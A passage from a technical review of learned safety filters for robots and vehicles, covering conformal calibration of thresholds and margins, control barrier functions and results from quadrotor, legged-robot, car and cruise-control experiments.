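| Plain | 4% | 11% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 56% | 67% |
| Joint | 4% | 11% | 20% | 32% | 43% | 54% | 64% |
| Separate | 4% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The choice of camera design makes no difference to how many safe actions are refused when a fifth of unsafe actions may pass, but it matters more as the limit becomes stricter. Cutting the allowed misses from 2 to 0.2 per cent raises the share of safe actions refused by 37 percentage points for the plain design and by only 12 for the separate one. A latent that leaves out the block gives some very dangerous actions the same low scores as harmless ones. A strict threshold has to be below those scores, so it refuses the harmless actions too.

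At the strictest limit, 0.2 per cent, 0.002 × 599 is about 1.2, so the threshold is the lowest score among the 598 unsafe actions. One unusual example can therefore determine how many safe actions the filter refuses. Calibration at this limit needs at least 499 unsafe examples, compared with 49 for a limit of 2 per cent.

Some of the refusals came from classifier errors rather than missing information. The plain latent contained almost nothing about the block, yet its filter refused far fewer safe actions than the classifier with no camera. The walls may have been easier to learn from the latent than from raw coordinates. The separate encoder did better than the reference classifier, which received the exact positions of the ball and the block but refused 26 per cent of safe actions at the 2 per cent limit. Since that classifier had all the information, many of its extra refusals must have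 been errors.

At the 2 per cent limit, about 45 per cent of the actions refused by the best filter, the separate design, were safe, compared with about 60 per cent for the plain design. These shares were high because most of the recorded actions were safe.

### Using safe examples as well as unsafe ones

Another way to reduce false positives is to improve the score. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a warning system for quadcopters from very few examples. A person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The simplest version of the system raises an alarm whenever the current state is close to one of these stopping points. The improved version also uses states from safe flights:

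score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A low score means danger. Suppose two states are each 1 away from the nearest unsafe example. The simple version treats them alike. If the first is 0.1 from the nearest safe example and the second is 3 away, their scores are 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and 1 − 9 = −8. A threshold between these scores raises an alarm only for the second state, which resembles no safe flight.

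The researchers tested this with a simulated quadcopter whose planner did not know about the obstacles in the room. They ran the test 20 times, each with 25 new crashes and a varying number of safe flights. At the same guaranteed miss rate, a system that used both safe and unsafe examples raised fewer false alarms than one that used only unsafe examples. A system that used only safe examples did badly because it raised an alarm at any unfamiliar starting position, even a harmless one.

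Because they had so few crashes, Feldman and colleagues scored each unsafe example against the remaining ones instead of setting some aside for calibration, and they prove that the guarantee still holds. The lowest miss rate that n examples can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), which is 3.8 per cent for 25. If they had kept only 10 for calibration, it would have been 9.1 per cent. The guarantee covers only the kinds of failure in the data. When they left out all crashes from one side of the room, the miss rate rose sharply as flights on that side became more common.

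The researchers also applied the system to a quadcopter that steers by camera through a gate. One of them watched 200 simulated flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The system used 30 of these and 100 safe flights, and compared images after compressing each one to a few hundred numbers. All the compression methods kept the average miss rate within its limit, but two simple statistical methods fitted to the safe flights raised fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large general-purpose image network used without further training.

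## Quadrotors and simulated walkers: safety margins that fail when the policy changes

Designers usually size a safety margin by measuring a model's errors on data recorded from one policy. A learning agent soon follows a different policy, and the model may be much less accurate on the new policy's actions. Kushwaha and Biron measured this effect on simulated quadrotors and walking robots. On one trained quadrotor policy, a margin meant to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors covered only 3 per cent.

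The current version of Kushwaha and Biron's study replaces two earlier ones. After an audit, they repeated every experiment and withdrew several claims, including a 96.8 per cent cut in violations on a quadrotor task. The benchmark software had started many episodes outside the angle limit without warning, and the path the quadrotor had to follow exceeded the speed limit on 41 per cent of its steps.

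### A limit on the speed of approach

Their filter uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach danger. Let h be the distance from a limit, such as a quadrotor's height above the lowest permitted altitude. Every action must satisfy:

next h ≥ (1 − η) × current h

With η = 0.5, a quadrotor 2 metres above the limit can descend to no less than 1 metre above it at the next step, then 0.5 metres, and so on. It can get very close to the limit but never cross it. A smaller η makes the approach more gradual and blocks more descents that would have been safe.

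To apply this rule, the filter has to predict the next h. It does so with a Koopman model, which describes the state with extra coordinates in which the motion is roughly linear. The extra coordinates are nonlinear functions of the original ones, such as position, speed and angle. Kushwaha and Biron added 64 of them for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and 256 for one that moves in three dimensions. If z is the enlarged state and u the action, the model is:

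next z ≈ Az + Bu

A and B are matrices fitted to data. Because z still includes the original coordinates, the predicted h changes linearly with the action, and the filter can quickly find the nearest action that meets the rule. The term Az predicts how the machine will drift when the action is zero, which the safety layer's formula does not. Thrust hardly changes a quadrotor's height within one step, so Kushwaha and Biron also apply the rule to a combination of height and vertical speed.

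Finally, they add a margin ρ for model error:

predicted next h ≥ (1 − η) × current h + ρ

In the example above, a margin of 0.1 requires a predicted height of at least 1.1 metres. If the true height turns out 0.1 metres lower than predicted, the quadrotor still meets the original rule. But the filter also blocks actions that would have left the quadrotor safely between 1 and 1.1 metres. When no available action meets the rule, the filter allows a shortfall but penalises it heavily.

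### Why the margin covered so few errors

Kushwaha and Biron set each margin to cover 95 per cent of the errors in episodes held out from fitting. On new episodes from the policy that had collected the data, the margins covered 94 to 96 per cent of errors. Coverage fell on policies trained later, generally by more when their actions differed more from those of the original policy.

The cause was how they had collected the data. They had run a trained policy and added a little random noise to its actions, which is a common method. Such a policy chooses nearly the same action whenever it is in the same state, so only about 3 per cent of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. As a result, the fitted model could not separate the effect of the action from what would have happened anyway.

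Suppose, for example, that a vehicle's next speed is v + u, where v is its current speed and u is the action, and the policy always brakes with u = −0.5v. Every recorded next speed is then 0.5v. The correct model, v + u, fits these data perfectly, but so do 0.5v, in which the action has no effect, and −u, in which its effect is reversed. Only data from actions that depart from the braking rule can distinguish these models.

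The three-dimensional quadrotor had a similar problem. The model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were wrong by +37, +352, +92 and −238 per cent. The last estimate had the wrong sign, so the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the quadrotor down. Coverage stayed close to its target near the original policy, so held-out data from that policy could not reveal the problem, as with the repetitive training actions of Dalal and colleagues.

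### More varied data or a larger margin

Kushwaha and Biron then collected new data with random variations of size 0.3 instead of 0.02 to 0.05. The table shows what share of errors the margin covered on trained policies.

| Task | Little variation: median | Little variation: lowest | More variation: median | More variation: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, holding position | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
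| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| 3D quadrotor, holding position | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

The new data brought median coverage on the quadrotors to between 88 and 96 per cent. Coverage remained poor for a few policies that drive the motors to their limits. In a controlled test of position holding, the errors in the 3D motor estimates shrank to between −25 and +12 per cent. The margins for the 2D quadrotor also became smaller, so better data can reduce both misses and needless refusals.

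Collecting such data is risky on a real machine because large random actions make it more likely to go out of control. In simulation, the only harm was one bad model fit. The quadrotor turned past 180 degrees in a runaway episode, and the software recorded this as a jump of almost a full circle. That single step distorted the whole model until the researchers corrected how they measured angles.

Kushwaha and Biron also tried keeping the poor model and recalculating the margin from the new policy's own errors. This restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. They divide the largest change in h that the motors can make in one step by the margin, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. The recalculated margins lowered this ratio to 1.9 for one quadrotor's altitude limits and to 0.71 for the other's, where even the strongest correction is smaller than the required margin.

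In a third test, the margin of a new model fitted to the later policy's data covered 96 per cent of the errors in held-out episodes. But an agent that is still learning would soon change its policy again and might need another model.

### Adapting the margin during training

More varied data did not solve the problem for Walker and HalfCheetah, two simulated legged robots that must stay below a speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron think the model represents the contact between feet and ground poorly. For these robots they adjusted the margin after every training step, using a method called adaptive conformal inference:

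new ρ = ρ + γ × (0.95 − c)

Here c is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. A covered error lowers the margin by 0.05γ, and an uncovered one raises it by 0.95γ. The two effects balance when the margin covers 19 errors out of 20. The margin keeps adjusting as the policy changes, unlike a threshold calibrated once.

| | Walker, fixed margin | Walker, adaptive margin | HalfCheetah, fixed margin | HalfCheetah, adaptive margin |
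|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps above the speed limit | 31.9% | 2.4% | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| Actions changed by the filter (approximate) | 10% | 26% | 53% | 86% |
| Return | 3,095 | 2,540 | 3,219 | 2,710 |

The adaptive margin nearly eliminated the violations, but the filter intervened more often and the return fell by 16 to 18 per cent. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because these robots get more reward for running faster than the limit allows. The figures do not separate the unavoidable loss from the loss caused by needless corrections.

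### Violations and returns compared with other methods

The main comparison used SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with five training runs per task. Kushwaha and Biron compared the filtered agent with plain SAC and with two versions that penalise violations, one with a fixed penalty weight and one whose weight adjusts during training to keep violations below 1 per cent of steps. Each cell below gives the return after training, followed by the share of steps on which the agent broke any limit.

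| Task | No filter | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 220 (6.3%) | 209 (0.0%) | 217 (0.0%) | 214 (0.0%) |
| 3D quadrotor, holding position | 222 (7.0%) | 214 (0.0%) | 218 (0.0%) | 223 (6.3%) |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 212 (12.2%) | 192 (0.0%) | 204 (0.0%) | 213 (12.6%) |
| Walker | 4,347 (87.9%) | 2,697 (0.0%) | 2,835 (1.3%) | 2,540 (2.4%) |
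| HalfCheetah | 10,194 (98.1%) | 2,751 (0.0%) | 2,681 (0.0%) | 2,710 (0.0%) |

On the quadrotor tasks and two pole-balancing tasks, the filtered SAC agent never broke a limit that the filter protects, while plain SAC broke one in up to 58 per cent of episodes. But for the 3D quadrotor, the filter protects only the limits on altitude and, when the quadrotor is holding position, on rotation about the vertical axis. The agent broke the other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, about as often as it did without the filter.

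This also explains most of the filtered agent's higher return on the 3D tasks. When the researchers kept the filter and added the adjusted penalty for the remaining limits, violations fell to zero and the returns fell to 219 and 204, almost the same as the 218 and 204 with the adjusted penalty alone. The filter still helped in pole balancing, where 4 and 10 per cent of episodes were unsafe with the penalty alone and none were unsafe with the combination.

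On the 3D tasks, the filter changed at most 0.1 per cent of the trained SAC agents' actions, so it can have blocked very few safe actions by that stage. Even very frequent interventions did not always lower the return. With a different learning algorithm, one version of the filter changed about 99 per cent of actions while the 3D quadrotor held its position, and the agent earned a return of 222, compared with 220 under the usual version, which changed 9 per cent.

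The filter's benefit during training was clearest on the 2D path-following task, where it covered every limit. The filtered agent broke a limit 5.7 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for the agent trained with a fixed penalty and 24.5 for the one trained with an adjusted penalty.

Kushwaha and Biron also made the 3D quadrotor 5 per cent heavier after training. The filtered agent then fell below the altitude limit in every episode, as did plain SAC and the agent with the adjusted penalty. With the fixed penalty, the failure rates were 65 and 73 per cent. The motors can vary thrust by only 10 per cent around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight uses up half of the available correction. Replacing the learned model with the benchmark's physical model, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, did not help.

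The filter also failed in a task where a small robot runs along a corridor. To avoid a wall, the robot must turn and then push, but the filter checks only the next step. With the filter, the robot broke the limit in 26 per cent of episodes, compared with 16 per cent with the adjusted penalty. Increasing the margin did not help, because the filter then required corrections that the robot could not make in one step.

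### When the margin changes the behaviour it was measured on

A new margin changes the filter's corrections even if the learning agent's policy stays the same, so the machine visits different states, where the model's errors may be larger. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a margin calibrated on a perfectly safe policy makes the system almost certain to fail.

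In their example, a position x must stay at or above 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign. The calibration policy always uses u = −0.3, which is safe because it increases x. Measuring the model's errors over two seconds under this policy gives a margin of about 1.34 for 90 per cent coverage. With that margin, the filter requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, because the model predicts that a positive u will increase x. At x = 0.5, the filter replaces −0.3 with 1.09. The position then falls at about 1.6 per second and soon drops below 0.

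In this example, the filter replaced only safe actions, and its corrections caused the accidents. A larger margin would have led to larger corrections in the same wrong direction.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose updating the margin in rounds, with an allowance for the effect of each update. Let q be the error bound measured under the current margin r, and suppose that changing the margin by one unit can change the errors by at most κ units. The next margin must satisfy:

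next r ≥ q + κ × |next r − r|

If r is 2, q is 1 and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid margin is (1 + 0.3 × 2)/1.3, or about 1.23. Dropping straight to 1 would be risky, because that value was measured from behaviour under the old margin.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. A margin that was calibrated only once covered the errors in 66.8 per cent of runs. Recalibrating it every round without an allowance raised this to 87.2 per cent, and the new rule raised it to 99.8 per cent. The poorer coverage caused no accidents with any of the three methods, since an error larger than the margin can cause one only when the vehicle is close enough to a limit.

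*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) restricts the new policy instead of enlarging the margin. It limits how much more likely an action can be under the new policy than under the policy used to collect the calibration data.

### Testing the finished controller on new episodes

Kushwaha and Biron avoid the circular problem by testing the policy and filter together after training. They first choose an acceptable risk of 5 per cent, a confidence level of 95 per cent and a list of margins, from eight times the calibrated margin down to zero. Starting with the largest margin, they run 300 new episodes and count how many break a protected limit. If at most 8 do, the margin passes and they test the next smaller one. They stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

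If the true risk were 5 per cent, 300 episodes would contain 15 unsafe ones on average, and the probability of seeing 8 or fewer would be below 5 per cent. With only 100 episodes, the test would allow a single unsafe one, since the probability of zero or one is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7 per cent

Testing several margins does not weaken the guarantee. The procedure can approve a margin that is too risky only if it passes the first such margin on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent because each margin is tested on new episodes. The test needs no assumptions about the accuracy of the model. It also searches for a margin smaller than the original, which can remove needless refusals.

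Of 80 trained agents, 68 received a certificate, and none of these exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 200 further episodes. On the quadrotor and pole tasks, all the SAC agents passed with no margin and lost no return. On at most 3 per cent of steps, the quadrotors came close enough to a limit for the margin to matter.

Walker was in this position on 69 per cent of steps and HalfCheetah on 99 per cent, so even rare errors added up. Walker broke its speed limit on only 2.4 per cent of steps, but about 80 per cent of its episodes contained at least one violation. The certified margins, which were one to four times the original, reduced the share of unsafe episodes to 0.1 per cent for both robots, largely because the certified policies move slowly. Walker's return fell 88 per cent, from 2,546 to 318, and HalfCheetah's fell 31 per cent, from 2,710 to 1,878.

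The same test works for agents trained without a filter. Of 120 such agents, 78 passed as they were, and 114 passed after the researchers added a filter. Plain SAC agents on the two legged robots passed only with the filter, which reduced their average return from 7,267 to 543. Much of the higher return had come from exceeding the speed limit.

A larger margin sometimes increased the return. Kushwaha and Biron repeated the test with a random disturbance in each episode, such as extra weight or a delayed action. On the 3D quadrotor, the certified margins reduced unsafe episodes from 19.3 to 1.0 per cent and raised the average return from 184 to 188, because fewer episodes failed. With 5 per cent extra weight, every flight had failed under the original margin, but most were safe under the certified margins.

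The order in which the margins are tested can affect the result. In pole balancing, the filter's requirements could not all be met at once with the largest margin, so every agent failed the first test and the procedure stopped. The researchers then ran a second list that started at the original margin, and every agent passed, but the combined procedure has a confidence level of only 90 per cent. A certificate also applies only to one fixed policy and filter under the tested conditions. Further training invalidates the certificate, so it cannot protect an agent during exploration.

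### Adaptive thresholds in other filters

Other recent filters adjust themselves during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that starts with a learned estimate of how safe each proposed action is. After each step, the filter compares this estimate with one that uses the new camera image. When earlier estimates were too optimistic, it raises the threshold below which it hands control to a fallback policy.

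The method guarantees that the share of errors larger than the allowance approaches a chosen target α. After T steps, the difference between the two is at most:

(the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁, plus λ) / (λT)

α₁ is the starting error rate and λ is the step size. With α₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the bound is 17/T, which is 2.8 percentage points after 600 steps but 34 points after 50. The guarantee does not restrict when the errors occur, so several could occur together at a dangerous bend. As with ordinary conformal calibration, a filter with a useless predictor can still satisfy the guarantee, in this case by handing over control on 80 per cent of steps.

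Huriot and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed thresholds on two simulated cars. The first made five trips past two obstacles in about 600 steps, and the second had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could. The table gives averages per run. "Rated unsafe" means the learned estimate was below its safety limit, not that the car collided.

| Task and threshold | Steps under the fallback | Steps rated unsafe | Goals reached |
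|---|---|---|---|
| First car, fixed | 10.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| First car, adaptive | 22.3 | 0.0 | 5 |
| First car with disturbed speed and steering, fixed | 18.2 | 3.4 | 5 |
| First car with disturbed speed and steering, adaptive | 25.7 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Second car, no filter | – | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Second car, fixed | 435.0 | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Second car, adaptive, 40% error target | 415.8 | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Second car, adaptive, 10% error target | 463.4 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

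In familiar conditions, the adaptive threshold more than doubled the first car's handovers, but the car still completed every trip. On the second car, it greatly reduced the number of steps rated unsafe, with a similar number of handovers. With either kind of threshold, however, the second car reached less than a quarter as many goals as it did without the filter.

An adaptive filter can respond only to errors that its signal detects. Cao and Bansal tested the method of Huriot and colleagues on a car that entered a slippery area and went 50 per cent faster than its world model predicted. The learned safety estimates were all wrong but agreed with one another, so the signal stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed.

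Cao and Bansal's filter compares the predicted latent with the one computed from the next camera image. It then evaluates an action by the worst latent within the recent range of error. In a test on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, delayed camera images made the model's predictions wrong. Their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In simulation, their filter left more tasks unfinished when the model was wrong, partly because the original policy had not learned to resume work after an interruption.

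Handing over control too early can also cause accidents. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five filters for a simulated car overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. They calibrated each filter's margin to how much the filter overestimated safety. The filter with the largest margin, 2.37, had violations in 22 per cent of 50 trials, while the one with the smallest, 0.87, had them in 2 per cent. Without a filter, the rate was 46 per cent.

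Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin activated the fallback policy far from danger, in situations that were rare in its training. Another possible reason is that the filter needed a large margin because it was the least accurate of the five. Like Kushwaha and Biron, they recommend testing the complete system on new runs, which measures the effect of both problems.

A cruise-control experiment gives the clearest comparison of margins and intervention rates. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran fixed driving policies 2,400 times with each filter, in simulations where the car's weight, engine response and road slope could differ from the filter's assumptions. A run counted as safe if the car kept its required following distance throughout.

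| Filter | Safe runs | Steps on which the filter changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | – |
| Barrier function, one model | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| Fixed margin | 88.9% | 6.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 89.0% | 6.6% |
| Adaptive margin and choice of models | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| Larger fixed margin | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| Barrier function, eight models | 99.0% | 8.0% |

No filtered car crashed, compared with 904 of the unfiltered ones. The safest filter required each action to satisfy the barrier rule under eight models with different car weights, slopes and engine strengths, rather than adding a margin for model error. It intervened more often than the filters with margins.

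Adaptation did not clearly beat a good fixed margin. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues chose a fixed margin using development runs, and it kept 162 of 180 new runs safe, compared with 158 for the adaptive filter. Adding a margin does not always increase the number of interventions. Adding one to an otherwise identical filter raised safe runs from 1,993 to 2,102 out of 2,400 and made the ride slightly jerkier, but it reduced the share of changed actions from 6.7 to 6.4 per cent, perhaps because braking earlier prevented some later corrections.
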